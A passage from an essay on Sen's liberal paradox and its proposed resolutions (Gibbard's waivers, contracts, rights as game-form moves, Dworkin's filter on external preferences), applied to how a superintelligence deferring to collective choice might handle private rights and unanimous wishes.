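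A deferring superintelligence would not necessarily meet such cases often. Each man can rank the three possible outcomes in six ways (ignoring ties), which makes thirty-six combinations. Only two of them produce a loop: the one in Sen's example and its mirror image, in which the prude would most like the lewd man to read the book and the lewd man would most like nobody to. In the other thirty-four, the system can respect both private choices and any agreement there is. If the men cared only about their own reading, the lewd man would read the book, the prude wouldn't, and neither would object. The conflict therefore needs a fairly specific pattern of preferences, though two in thirty-six is not an estimate of how common it is, because real preferences aren't random draws.

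Literal unanimity is also rare, since among eight billion people somebody will almost always disagree. But most people won't care who reads a book in a stranger's house. Under a common stronger version of the Pareto principle, a change should go ahead if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off by their own preferences. The indifferent billions then don't block anything, and two people's agreement about a book is enough to bring back the loop.

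The pattern may also require less unusual preferences in a large population than in a small one. In the book case, each man cared more about the other's reading than about his own, which seems rather unusual. Mild nosiness is enough if there are enough people and they all have it. Suppose 102 people each care 100 units about having pink bedroom walls and 1 unit about each other person's walls being white. All of them prefer a world in which every bedroom is white to one in which every bedroom is pink, because each gives up 100 units and gains 101. Now start from the white world and let people choose their own wall colour. Ada paints her room pink, then Ben paints his, and so on. Each step leads to a higher-ranked world, because the person whose room it is prefers the change and has the right to decide. But the last step reaches the all-pink world, which everyone ranks below the start.

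Sen's theorem rules out only a guarantee of meeting all three aims in every case, so a designer can keep all three by deciding in advance which gives way when they conflict. The system might follow unanimous wishes except where they override a private choice, or protect private choices except where everyone would prefer otherwise. For the prude and the lewd man, which aim should give way may depend on whether they are allowed to agree that the prude will read the book if the lewd man doesn't.

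## A marriage and a bargain: giving way on a right or on a wish

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found the same loop as in the readers' example in a case about marriage. In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), he argued that the way out is for someone to give up a right. Angelina most wants to marry Edwin, but she would rather marry the judge, who is willing, than stay single. Edwin most wants to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge.

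| | Edwin | Angelina |
|---|---|---|
| Best | both stay single | Edwin marries Angelina |
| Second | Edwin marries Angelina | the judge marries Angelina |
| Worst | the judge marries Angelina | both stay single |

Edwin has a right not to marry, so the collective ranking puts both staying single above his marrying Angelina. Angelina has a right to marry a willing man, so it puts her marrying the judge above both staying single. But Edwin and Angelina would both rather she married Edwin than the judge, and the judge wants whatever Angelina wants, so the ranking also puts her marrying Edwin above her marrying the judge. Each option now ranks below another, so none is best.

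This case has the same structure as the book case. If "both stay single" replaces "nobody reads", "Edwin marries Angelina" replaces "the prude reads", and "the judge marries Angelina" replaces "the lewd man reads", then Edwin's ranking matches the prude's and Angelina's matches the lewd man's. But the stakes are higher, and someone who would readily tell the prude to put up with reading Lawrence for an afternoon may hesitate to tell Edwin to put up with being married to Angelina for life.

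### Edwin gives up his right

If Edwin insists on staying single, Angelina will use her own right to marry the judge, the outcome Edwin likes least. Because insisting on his right would leave him worse off than marrying her, Gibbard's rule treats Edwin as waiving it. The collective ranking then puts Edwin marrying Angelina first, the judge marrying her second, and both Edwin and Angelina staying single last, so Edwin marries Angelina. In the book case, the prude waives his right to refuse because the lewd man will read the book if the prude doesn't, so the prude reads it.

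In *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, the economist Edi Karni (1976) restates Gibbard's general test for when a person waives a right to x over y. The person waives it if a chain of available states leads from x to some third state z that he likes no better than y, and each step in the chain either has everyone's support or uses somebody else's right. Edwin's chain has one step, from both staying single to Angelina marrying the judge. Angelina's right survives the same test, but she never uses it, and its only effect is to make Edwin waive his.

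Gibbard proved that rights which give way like this never conflict with unanimity, whatever people prefer. But waiving a right is ordinarily something a person does, and here the waiver is calculated from the rankings without asking Edwin whether he wants to waive it.

Karni objects that Angelina and Edwin can each bluff about their preferences. Suppose Angelina would rather stay single than marry the judge. Then she has no use for her right against Edwin, his right stands, and both stay single. But if she claims that she would marry the judge rather than stay single, the test makes Edwin waive his right, and she gets the husband she wanted. Edwin can save his right by claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. If neither backs down, Angelina marries the judge, which is the worst outcome for both of them. Karni concludes that the result depends on the players'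 personalities, their information and the rules under which they negotiate, and that an outcome reached through threats and cheating is hard to call just.

A superintelligence that knew what Angelina really wanted could ignore her announcement, which would remove most of this difficulty. That knowledge would help less if she deliberately became fond of the judge, and she has a reason to do so if being sincerely willing to marry him wins her Edwin. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, includes the way people form their preferences in an interdependent society among the concerns that the paradox raises.

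Karni's other difficulty is harder to remove. If the judge is not available, the chain that took away Edwin's right disappears, because it ran through a state that is no longer possible, and Edwin stays single. If the judge is available, Edwin marries Angelina, even though nobody marries the judge in either case. This problem isn't specific to Gibbard's formula. Karni proves that no rule can handle every set of rankings, respect unanimity, depend only on how people rank the available options, give everyone a right of this kind, and keep the same choice when an unchosen option is removed.

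One can defend the dependence on the judge, since his presence changes what Edwin's refusal leads to. But it has an odd consequence when a superintelligence can add a great many options. If rankings and rights stay fixed, adding options can create new chains but can't break old ones, so people waive the same rights or more. By finding Angelina a suitor where she had none, a superintelligence could deprive Edwin of his right to stay single without acting on Edwin himself.

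### Edwin gives up his wish

In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), Sen complained that when meddling preferences cause a loop, Gibbard's remedy always gives up the personal right and never the Pareto principle. The legal scholar Howard Chang reports and answers this complaint in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). He points out that a nosy wish prevails only over a personal wish of the same person, who ranks the nosy wish higher. If Edwin minds the judge more than he minds marriage, a liberal should not tell him that his priorities are wrong.

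Sen's own remedy starts from a person who has nosy wishes like anybody else but respects other people's rights, so he doesn't ask for all of his preferences to count. Edwin has a right to stay single rather than marry Angelina, and Angelina has a right to marry the judge rather than stay single. Together these rights rank the judge marrying Angelina first, both staying single second, and Edwin marrying her third. If Edwin respects rights, he asks the system to count only those of his preferences that fit this ranking. The only one that fits is his preference for staying single over marrying Angelina. He would still rather marry her than lose her to the judge, but he doesn't want society to act on that preference.

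Without Edwin's preference between the two marriages, there is no unanimous preference, and Angelina marries the judge. Angelina could instead break the loop by withdrawing her own preference for Edwin over the judge.

| | What Edwin gives up | The marriage | The book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard | his right to stay single | Edwin marries Angelina | the prude reads |
| Sen | his wish to keep Angelina from the judge | the judge marries Angelina | the lewd man reads |

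Sen's remedy has the uncomfortable result of an outcome that Edwin and Angelina both like less than marrying each other. It is attractive for a superintelligence that defers to collective choice because Edwin himself holds back his jealous preference, so the designers don't have to decide that jealousy doesn't count. But if neither Edwin nor Angelina has such a scruple, the remedy doesn't apply, and the system still has to decide what to do.

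It also needs care on a large scale. Suppose Edwin withdraws his wish and Angelina doesn't. If the system follows the stronger version of the Pareto principle and reads his silence as indifference, Angelina's wish alone is enough to rank her marrying Edwin above her marrying the judge, and the loop returns. So the system would have to distinguish people who have no view from people who have one but don't want it counted, which an ordinary ballot can't do. It would also have to let a withdrawn wish block the agreement.

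### The readers sign a contract

Under Gibbard's test, we infer that Edwin gives up his right. A simpler approach is to let people give up their rights themselves, by agreement. The prude promises to read the book, the lewd man promises not to, and both prefer this outcome to the one in which the lewd man reads it.

Many writers have thought that this disposes of the paradox. The economist Peter Bernholz argued in 1974 that nobody would apply a rule such as liberalism under all circumstances. His *Is a paretian liberal really impossible* (Bernholz 1975) appeared in the same journal issue as a reply from Sen. The political theorist Russell Hardin, whom Chang quotes, called Sen "transparently wrong", since the right to make contracts is among the most important that liberals defend. The philosopher John Holbo had the same reaction when he first met the case. His *Lewd and Prude* (Holbo 2009)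 calls the two men "prize idiots" who are using their freedom exactly as liberalism allows. To guarantee that the lewd man gets the book, somebody would have to forbid the two men to trade.

The philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1986 that this needn't conflict with having a personal sphere, because liberalism protects the sphere "against unwanted interference, not against use in trading with others." The title of his essay refers to both *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and Doctor Fischer's party, from a Graham Greene novel in which a rich man gives expensive presents to guests who let him humiliate them. One can find the party vile, and Fischer's preferences worse, and still think that the guests had a right to go. Barry separates two questions that Sen's book case combines: whether a preference is objectionable, and whether anyone may stop people from satisfying it by agreement.

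In 1987, Harel and Nitzan worked out a version of the trade in which the men exchange the rights themselves. The lewd man gets to decide whether the prude reads or nobody does, and the prude gets to decide whether the lewd man reads or nobody does. The lewd man puts the prude reading above nobody reading, and the prude puts nobody reading above the lewd man reading. The collective ranking is then the prude reading, nobody reading, the lewd man reading. It has no loop, and it agrees with both men's preference for the prude reading over the lewd man reading.

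The trade is neat algebraically but looks worse when applied to marriage. The same swap would let Angelina decide whether Edwin stays single and let Edwin decide whether she may marry the judge. Many societies have let one person hold another's right to choose a spouse, and liberals spent a long time getting rid of the practice. The amount of control traded also matters. If the lewd man gains control over the prude's reading in general, and not just over this book this week, the prude has given up much more than the choice of how to spend an afternoon.

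*Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (Basu, 2007) discusses the idea behind this, the principle of free contract, which holds that the government shouldn't stop adults from voluntarily agreeing to something that does no harm to others. Basu finds the principle ill-defined, partly because it relies on an account of what is voluntary. If Angelina would marry the judge anyway, she is only telling Edwin how things stand, and his proposal looks like a free choice. If she would marry the judge only to punish Edwin, his proposal looks more like yielding to a threat, though the rankings can be the same in both cases.

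### Sen's replies

Sen answered the contract solution in several ways, and a superintelligence affects each of them differently.

Sen observed that the deal is hard to enforce, because once the lewd man has handed over the book, he can't be sure that the prude reads it. The prude has reason to pretend, since he would most like nobody to read it. Chang thinks this misses the point because a trade can be hard to carry out and still be desirable, and Sen conceded this. *The Right to Give Up Rights* (Basu, 1984) had examined a related problem, the incentives that people face under any system of voluntary waivers.

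Sen also objected that enforcing the contract would mean policing private life. Someone would have to check that the prude was really reading and not just turning the pages, and a society that sent officers to do this would lose more liberty than the contract expressed. Daniel Davies, commenting on Holbo's post as "dsquared", argued similarly that if the deal is a real contract and the lewd man picks up a copy of the book a week later, the state will order him to pay a penalty and jail him if he refuses. Another commenter replied that nobody need involve the state in an agreement between friends. Holbo thought liberals had always accepted that the state would enforce some stupid contracts, and could rule out the worst, such as selling oneself into slavery.

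Sen's remaining reply is that a liberal might not want the deal. He thought Barry had asked only whether anyone would stop the men from making it, when the issue was whether they would seek it. If people attach some importance to minding their own business, Sen wrote, "that odd contract need not in fact materialize."

Chang answers that if the lewd man turns the deal down out of principle, then, all things considered, he doesn't prefer the prude to read. The preference is no longer unanimous, so there is no conflict with the Pareto principle. Sen resists this by separating what people choose from what would make them happier. Both men might be happier with the prude reading even though one of them declines to arrange it. Chang sees little reason to accept a principle that still counts a benefit after the person has refused it. He imagines a society of one woman, who would enjoy a certain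 book but doesn't read it because of a moral commitment. Under a principle based on her enjoyment, it would be an improvement if she read the book, yet nobody would see a paradox in leaving her alone.

Chang is right that the unanimity has gone, but the dispute still matters for a system that takes its goals from people's preferences. A system that defers to what people would enjoy will keep pressing the deal on a man who has turned it down, while one that defers to what they choose will stop. Chang also raises a harder question about why the liberal lewd man would refuse. He can't very well be protecting the prude's right not to read, because the prude wants to give that right up. That leaves his own freedom to read, which he wants less than he wants the prude to read. Sen accepts that this is a dilemma, and calls it one of personal behaviour, about what a person should do with a nosy wish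 he has the means to satisfy.

### Every deal drafted and enforced

Suppose a superintelligence could predict which deals people would accept, draft them, and enforce them. The prude could then no longer get away with only pretending to read, because the system would detect it.

However, the system would know by watching the prude closely. He could hold *Lady Chatterley's Lover* without reading it, so to make sure he reads it, the system would have to track his eyes, quiz him, or inspect his thoughts. It would also have to watch the lewd man to make sure he never finds another copy.

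A social state includes everything about everyone's private life, so the deal leads to a fourth state, in which the prude reads the book while a superintelligence monitors his attention, rather than the state the two men ranked, in which he just reads it. He may like the fourth state less than letting the lewd man have the book. If so, the two men never unanimously preferred the deal. A careful system would describe the monitoring before asking anyone to sign, and many odd contracts would probably then go unsigned.

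Two people might both accept the monitoring, particularly if the system told nobody what it saw beyond whether each was keeping his promise. A liberal would find it hard to object to such a deal if both were well-informed adults who actually signed it. But a system that could predict that the prude would agree might treat his agreement as given, skip the signing and hand him the book. It would then be applying Gibbard's test to a man it hadn't asked. A correct prediction that someone would consent isn't consent, because being asked gives him the chance to refuse for a reason he discovers only then.

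The system could also go wrong by suggesting too many bargains. People stay out of each other's lives partly because it doesn't occur to them to make offers like the lewd man's. A system that drafted every mutually welcome bargain and presented it to the parties would make those offers on their behalf, including for people who would otherwise have minded their own business. Sen's point about what a liberal would seek suggests a modest rule, that the system should help with deals people bring to it and not go looking for them.

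Scale also matters. If the 102 mildly nosy people from the earlier example signed a contract to have white bedroom walls, each would come out 1 unit ahead. Organising the contract by hand among strangers would take far more effort than that gain is worth. A superintelligence could organise one among a billion such people in an afternoon. They would gain enormously by their own standards, but their bedrooms would all be white and subject to inspection.

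This is still better for Ada than majority rule. If she doesn't care about anybody else's walls, she has no reason to sign, and her bedroom stays pink. But the signers can now pay her. A billion people can raise a large sum by contributing a little each, and the first to accept such offers will be those who most need the money. Davies gives the example of people who want to pay drug addicts to be sterilised. Both sides may prefer that deal to none, and Basu's doubt about calling such deals "voluntary" fully applies.

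Perfect enforcement also removes the chance to change one's mind. Courts usually order someone who breaks a contract to pay damages rather than do what he promised. English law went further with engagements and stopped treating them as enforceable contracts in the same year that Sen published his theorem. Edwin could therefore propose to Angelina and change his mind without being liable for breach of contract. A superintelligence could easily hold him to his word, and would do so if it deferred to the agreement rather than to him.

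Suppose instead that the superintelligence lets people leave any deal about their private lives whenever they like. The prude might still keep his half of the bargain, because he knows that if he stops reading, the lewd man will take the book, and he would rather read on than allow that. With his permission, the system could tell the lewd man whether he is still reading. But once the prude has finished the book, the lewd man has what he wanted and no further reason to leave it alone, so only force or his own good faith would stop him from reading it. The prude can foresee this, so unless he trusts the lewd man he won't sign, and the lewd man will read the book, as he would have without a superintelligence.

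## Two people choosing shirts: rights as moves rather than rankings

The loops over the book and the marriage both need a wish that two people share, but Gibbard's 1974 paper contains a loop that doesn't. A conformist wants to wear the same colour shirt as a woman he knows. She is a nonconformist and wants to wear a different colour from him. Each owns a white shirt and a blue one, and everything else stays the same, so there are four social states.

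| | The conformist | The nonconformist |
|---|---|---|
| Best | both in white | he in blue, she in white |
| Second | both in blue | he in white, she in blue |
| Third | he in blue, she in white | both in white |
| Worst | he in white, she in blue | both in blue |

Suppose he wants their shirts to match and she wants them to differ. Each is decisive over their own shirt, meaning that the collective ranking follows that person's preference whenever two states differ only in that shirt. If we list his colour first, the collective ranking puts white-white above blue-white (his preference), blue-white above blue-blue (hers), blue-blue above white-blue (his), and white-blue above white-white (hers). This is a cycle, and it arises without the Pareto principle.

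Sen's minimal liberalism doesn't produce this loop, because it might let the conformist control his shirt only when she wears white, and let her control hers only when he wears blue. But it is hard to see why he should lose control of his shirt when she changes hers. The economist Kotaro Suzumura (2007) makes the same point in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* by asking why Ian should be free to paint his bedroom pink when everyone else's is yellow but not when everyone else's is blue. Gibbard therefore made each person decisive over every pair of states that differ only in that person's own affairs, and proved that no rule can respect all these rights for every possible set of rankings.

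The four states form the corners of a square, where each side joins two states that differ in one person's shirt. Suzumura also shows that rights can clash with each other if and only if a route like the one around this square, along pairs that belong to more than one person, leads back to where it started. The rights in the book case form no such circuit, so Sen needed the Pareto principle to get a contradiction.

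### Getting dressed

In real life, each of these two people would choose their own shirt. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argued in 1992 that this reveals a flaw in Sen's definition of a right. Suppose neither knows what the other will wear, and each plays safe by choosing the shirt whose worst result is less bad. If he wears white, she might wear blue, which is his worst outcome. If he wears blue, the worst result is that she wears white, which he ranks third. So he wears blue, and by the same reasoning she wears white. He now wishes he had worn white, and since that state differs from the actual one only in his shirt, Sen's definition implies that his right was violated. But he owned a white shirt and nobody stopped him from wearing it; he chose blue because he didn't know what she would wear.

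Being decisive would also guarantee that he matches her, because his preferences would rule out both states in which their colours differ. Owning two shirts doesn't give anyone that power. He can choose what he wears, but whether it matches depends on her. Sen himself wrote that society should permit a person "absolute freedom" in choosing how to sleep, which sounds more like permission to act than control over a ranking.

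The philosopher Robert Nozick had sketched an alternative in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his account, people exercise their rights as they choose, which "fixes some features of the world", and society then ranks whatever possibilities are left, if any. If Nozick has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, the possibilities in which he lives in New York are excluded before any collective ranking begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought people had such rights before any government or social contract, and that these rights limit what institutions may do.

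Peter Gärdenfors in 1981 and Robert Sugden in 1985 formalized this idea, and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed it further. They use a game form, which is a game without the players' preferences. It specifies the players, the moves open to each, the possible outcomes, and the outcome of every combination of moves. A person's right is her freedom to make any of her permitted moves, together with other people's obligation not to make forbidden ones. For example, a host may invite someone to a party or not, and a person with an invitation may accept or decline. Getting an invitation at gunpoint is forbidden, and under the rules anyone who tries it may go to prison.

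Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, argued that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading characterization of liberty and that Sen's 1983 defence of it failed. Their disagreement later widened to welfare economics in general. According to *What should a liberal economist (not) do?*, Sugden regards his own standard as procedural and seems to think Sen's is unintentionally paternalistic, while Sen thinks this exaggerates the difference.

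If rights are moves, whether a person has a right doesn't depend on what she prefers. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura imagine a Hindu who longs to be a martyr. A government that executed him for his religion would violate his rights, even though he would have arranged the execution himself if he could. Sen had also recognized that how an outcome comes about matters. Someone who would always choose vegetarian food loses something if another person serves it to her without giving her a choice. A superintelligence that dressed everybody each morning in what they would have picked would match their preferences perfectly but leave them no move to make in deciding what to wear.

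### When the loops disappear

The shirt loop arises because what he wants to wear depends on what she wears. If instead each has a favourite colour whatever the other wears, their rights can't form a loop. Each step would have to move somebody into a colour they like better, and to get back to the start that person would have to change into one they like less. This holds for any number of people.

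Dougherty and Edward (2022), in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, define a form of unconditional preference that rules out cycles in this way, as long as the rule doesn't also have to obey the Pareto principle. If it does, the problem returns. The 102 mildly nosy people are an example, since each wants her own bedroom pink whatever colour the others have.

Dougherty and Edward then define a stronger condition, which makes a person's preferences about her own private matters independent of everything else. Under this condition no cycles occur, with or without the Pareto principle. The condition is demanding, as their remarks on the book case indicate. The prude dislikes reading the book, so he would have to prefer the lewd man reading it to reading it himself. That reverses his half of the unanimous preference and removes the cycle. He could still have opinions about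 the lewd man's reading, as long as they never outweighed his preference about his own. *On the possibility of Paretian liberalism* (2023) points out that a similar condition, called self-supporting preferences, dates from 1981.

So the conflict disappears if everyone puts their own private life first, but some people have nosy preferences and don't. When Dougherty and Edward replace these conditions with a much weaker one that allows every possible ranking, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of non-private features in a social state grows. Their earlier paper, *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, tested numerically whether conflict is rarer in large populations than in committees, and found that adding people or protected pairs made it more likely. The simulations in the later paper use randomly drawn rankings, so they can't be used to estimate how often a global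 system would meet a conflict.

### A result that everyone likes less

Treating rights as moves gets rid of Gibbard's loop, because whatever two people put on, some outcome follows and nobody has broken a rule. Sen's conflict with the Pareto principle remains, and defenders of this approach don't claim otherwise. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura conjectured that Sen's problem "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual right".

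Suzumura shows why by giving each man in the book case his own copy. The prude ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as neither man reading, only the prude, only the lewd man, and both. The lewd man ranks them as both, only the prude, only the lewd man, and neither. Whatever the other does, the prude prefers not to read and the lewd man prefers to read. So only the lewd man reads, although both would rather that only the prude did. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself given what the other does, and the result is worse for both than another they could have reached.

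Suppose a superintelligence leaves private choices alone and defers to collective preferences on everything else. It never has to rank the ways two people might dress, so the shirt loop isn't a problem for it. Sen's theorem doesn't rule this policy out either, because the policy drops the theorem's condition of always following unanimous preferences. When both men want only the prude to read, the superintelligence ignores their wish. It also leaves the 102 pink bedrooms pink, unless their owners agree among themselves to change them.

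This is easy to accept when the matter is books or paint, but the same pattern can involve higher stakes. Suppose each person would like to take antibiotics for every mild infection, but everyone would rather live in a world where nobody did, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. If taking medicine counts as private, the system has to let resistance spread even though everyone would prefer otherwise. Most people would conclude that taking antibiotics isn't a private matter, and they may be right. But a designer who removes a matter from the private list whenever a unanimous wish is important enough has gone back to letting the Pareto principle override rights.

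### Staying out of the way

Even a system with a settled list of private matters could interfere with them indirectly. Suppose Ada paints her bedroom pink, and society then ranks the states that are still possible. Most people might want to punish her by paving the courtyard or sending her to the back of the queue for surgery. Courtyards and hospital queues are collective matters, so a system that only removed her walls from the ranking would carry out the punishment. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura interpret a right to dress differently as including protection from penalties for doing so. A superintelligence that respected this protection would have to stop people's feelings about Ada's walls from influencing decisions about the courtyard. It would therefore have to exclude some preferences from collective decisions, as well as leaving some choices to individuals.

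A superintelligence that can predict people's choices could settle whose preference is satisfied just by sharing a prediction. Suppose he is a conformist who wants their shirts to match, and she is a nonconformist who wants them to differ. In each of the four possible combinations, one of them would like to change, so whoever dresses last, knowing what the other has on, gets the result they prefer. If the superintelligence predicted her choice and told him, their shirts would match. If it told her his choice, they would differ. Each could still choose either shirt, so neither would have lost a permitted move. In his book example, Suzumura assumes that neither man has a right to know the other's choice beforehand. With a superintelligence, that assumption would have to become an explicit rule.

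### Which moves to protect

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura acknowledged that society must decide which moves to permit, called this an important question, and set it aside. Sen thought everything depended on the answer. He replied in 1992 that "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", because a form alone doesn't explain why some moves deserve protection and others don't.

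Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, give an example of a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. The railway company could adopt rules that let the smoker smoke and the non-smoker stay or leave, or rules that let him smoke only with her permission. He would most like to smoke alone, and she would most like to stay in clean air. Under the first rules he smokes and she leaves, while under the second she refuses permission and he doesn't smoke. The company decides who has the right when it chooses the rules, but it can't use freedom of choice to decide between them, because both sets leave both passengers free to make any permitted move.

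*On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes a difference between shirts and marriages. Any combination of shirts is possible, but Angelina can't marry Edwin while he stays single. Treating a matter as private whenever everyone's choices can combine in every way would give us a test that doesn't depend on anybody's values, but smoking in a train compartment would pass it too. The smoker can light up whether or not the other passenger minds, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the air in the compartment his private business.

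The economist Michael Farrell faced the same difficulty in 1976. He proposed grouping social states into bundles whose members differ only in private matters, so that society picks a bundle and individuals pick within it. In the courtyard example, society would choose the tree or the pond, and Ada would choose her walls either way. Farrell admitted that drawing the boundaries would involve value judgements and probably a great deal of political dispute, because some people want to leave much to individuals and others very little.

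A deferring superintelligence could ask humanity to draw the boundaries. Suzumura and Yoshihara model a society that does something like this. People judge sets of rules together with the outcomes they lead to, a democratic procedure combines these judgements, and people then play by the chosen rules. Suzumura and Yoshihara find conditions under which such a procedure can choose a liberal set of rules when everyone is self-interested. The assumption of self-interest helps, since people who care only about their own lives have little reason to want control over anyone else's.

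Agreeing on the rules doesn't guarantee agreement about the results either. In another of Suzumura's examples, two men prefer a system that leaves religion and reading to each person over one that imposes a common religion. Under the system they prefer, each makes the reading choice that suits him best, but both would rather swap choices.

People with nosy preferences will also have them about where the line between private and public goes. If the system lets a majority decide what counts as private, the neighbours who wanted Ada's walls white can vote that the colour of a bedroom is a public matter. If adding something to the private list required unanimity, Ben alone could keep her walls off it, and if removing something required unanimity, the smoker could block any attempt to take his right off the list once it was there. Nozick would say that Ada's rights don't depend on any vote, but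 a superintelligence that followed him would be taking its list of rights from him rather than from collective choice. Ada's neighbours could agree with him that people have rights no vote can override and still insist that a bedroom whose pink walls show from the courtyard is partly their business.

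## A segregated law school: counting only what people want for themselves

If Ada's neighbours can vote on which matters are private, a list of private matters won't protect her bedroom. A designer could instead apply a filter, a rule that leaves out some preferences, or parts of them, before the collective count. The simplest kind sorts preferences by what they are about and keeps only what people want for themselves. Ben's dislike of Ada's pink walls would then not count, either in deciding their colour or in deciding who chooses it.

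John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of ignoring such dislikes in *On Liberty* (1859). He knew that people who want to suppress a practice often claim that it injures them. His example is a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's feelings, replies that they disregard his by keeping up their abominable worship. Mill answers that there is "no parity" between the bigot's feelings and the worshippers', any more than between a thief's desire for a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. He applies this to a country whose Muslim majority forbids everyone to eat pork. He grants that the majority's disgust is sincere, but thinks that other people's tastes are none of its business.

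The purse comparison works only if we already know who owns the purse. Ben could agree that a thief's desires don't count and still deny that the look of the building is Ada's concern alone. A century later, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to reach Mill's conclusion from a different premise, that public decisions should treat people as equals.

### An unprejudiced committee

In the mid-1940s Heman Sweatt, a black man, applied to the University of Texas Law School, which refused him because state law reserved it for whites. In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950) the Supreme Court ruled in his favour on the narrow ground that the separate law school Texas had provided for black students was not equal to the white one. In *The DeFunis Case* (The New York Review of Books, February 1976), Dworkin asked the more general question of what would be wrong with excluding black students if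 doing so satisfied more preferences than it frustrated.

Dworkin makes the case for Texas as strong as he can by imagining an admissions committee whose members have no racial prejudice. They find that the state's corporate firms need more lawyers but would lose their clients if they hired black ones, however skilful, or that former students will stop giving money if the school admits a black applicant. They deplore these facts but still conclude that exclusion does more good than harm. Dworkin thinks it plausible that most preferences in post-war Texas did favour segregation, even after allowing for how strongly people felt. A superintelligence that deferred to collective choice could likewise reproduce other people's prejudices without having any of its own.

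Sweatt can't object merely that the policy disadvantages him, because every admissions policy disadvantages somebody. Selecting for intelligence, for example, disadvantages the less intelligent. Dworkin distinguishes equal treatment, which is getting the same share of something, from treatment as an equal, which is getting the same concern and respect. If a disease is killing one child and only making the other uncomfortable, a parent who flips a coin for the last dose of medicine gives them equal treatment but doesn't treat them as equals. Sweatt has a right to treatment as an equal when the school chooses its admissions policy. His loss must therefore count, but a large enough gain to others may outweigh it, and the committee can claim that it did.

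Dworkin objects to what the committee counts as a gain. He calls a preference for a policy personal if it rests on the goods or opportunities the person would enjoy himself, and external if it rests on those the policy gives to other people or takes from them. A white applicant may favor segregation both because it improves his own chances of a place and because he holds black people in contempt. If officials count only personal preferences, Sweatt's chances depend on how many people want the same things he does and how strongly. If they count external preferences too, his chances also depend on what other people think of him.

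### The pool and the theatre

Dworkin illustrates the distinction with a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both. Suppose 4 residents want to swim, 5 want to go to the theatre, and 3 don't swim but back the pool because they admire sport.

| | Pool | Theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Want it for themselves | 4 | 5 |
| Want it for others | 3 | 0 |
| All preferences | 7 | 5 |
| Personal preferences only | 4 | 5 |

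The pool wins by 7 to 5 if the town counts everyone, and the theatre wins by 5 to 4 if it counts only personal preferences. Dworkin calls the first result a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their own preferences and from those of people who are pleased on their behalf. The pool would still win by 7 to 5 if the 3 non-swimmers had no interest in sport but thought the theatre immoral. The theatregoers would then lose because other people disapproved of them.

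This matters more when people need the good. Dworkin imagines healthy citizens who hold racist political theories and want scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than a black patient who needs it more. Affection can have the same effect. Suppose two children are equally ill, there is one dose, and one child has forty devoted relatives while the other is an orphan. A system that adds the relatives' wishes to the patients' wishes will always treat the child with the larger family.

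Dworkin uses the filter to answer a familiar objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the best policy is the one that most satisfies people's preferences in total. If enough people strongly want to suppress homosexuality, the theory seems to require suppression. But their preference is external, so a utilitarian who counts only personal preferences reaches Mill's conclusion without adding a separate principle of liberty. The filter also lets Ada choose her wall colour, because hers is the only personal preference about her room. The 102 mildly nosy people keep their pink bedrooms because the filter ignores what they want for one another.

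The filter also handles some cases that a fixed list of private matters handles badly. When everyone's antibiotic use breeds resistant bacteria, each person wants working medicine for herself, so her preference counts in full. The man downstairs who knows about the lead in the pink paint has an external preference about Ada's walls, but the system can ignore that preference and still use his information. The child in the flat has its own interest in not being poisoned.

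### Hart's objection

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody in the pool example is counted twice, because the swimmer and his disinterested neighbour each have one preference, which counts once. Double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. Ignoring the neighbour's preference because he wants something for someone else would be "undercounting", which Hart thinks is presumably as bad as double counting.

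Hart's best example is the 1967 reform that legalised sex between men in England. Homosexual men were a small minority, so the reform needed support from people who cared about a liberty they had no use for themselves. Hart thinks the votes of liberal heterosexuals may well have tipped the balance against heterosexuals who opposed the change. It is hard to see how counting those votes failed to treat anybody as an equal.

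Hart allows that hostile preferences are more troubling than friendly ones, but he argues that this is because they deny people liberty or respect, not because they concern other people. He also doubts that outvoting someone on such grounds expresses contempt. The message to the minority may only be "You and your supporters are too few." A majority can believe that a practice is sinful and forbid it out of concern for people it regards as equals.

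Hart's reading of the message depends on the losers being able to try again. English reformers lost several times before they won, and Hart concedes that prejudice can unite a majority that never gives a despised minority a fair hearing. A superintelligence's design would determine whether the losers could try again. If it recorded people's preferences once and acted on them permanently, the minority couldn't win later by recruiting more supporters.

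Chang quotes Dworkin's reply that the phrase about double counting was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". Dworkin rests the argument on the example of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. Utilitarians hold that everybody's preferences deserve equal weight. They can't be neutral about a preference that simply denies this, so they must work to defeat it.

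Chang agrees that such preferences shouldn't count, but he doesn't think counting them would be a contradiction. A utilitarian can believe a political theory is false, try to talk people out of it, and meanwhile count their wishes along with everyone else's. The result is consistent but awkward, because some people lose things they want for themselves so that others can enjoy seeing a false theory put into practice, and the utilitarian has to ask which theories are popular instead of which are true.

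Dworkin's reply also doesn't apply to the people who admire sport, since they have no theory about whose preferences should count. It doesn't apply to Chang's example either, a white man who wishes black people well but takes more pleasure in the success of other whites. Chang would exclude this man's sympathy too, because it is partial. Utilitarians try to give everyone's interests equal concern, and counting wishes that come from unequal concern would bring the partiality back in.

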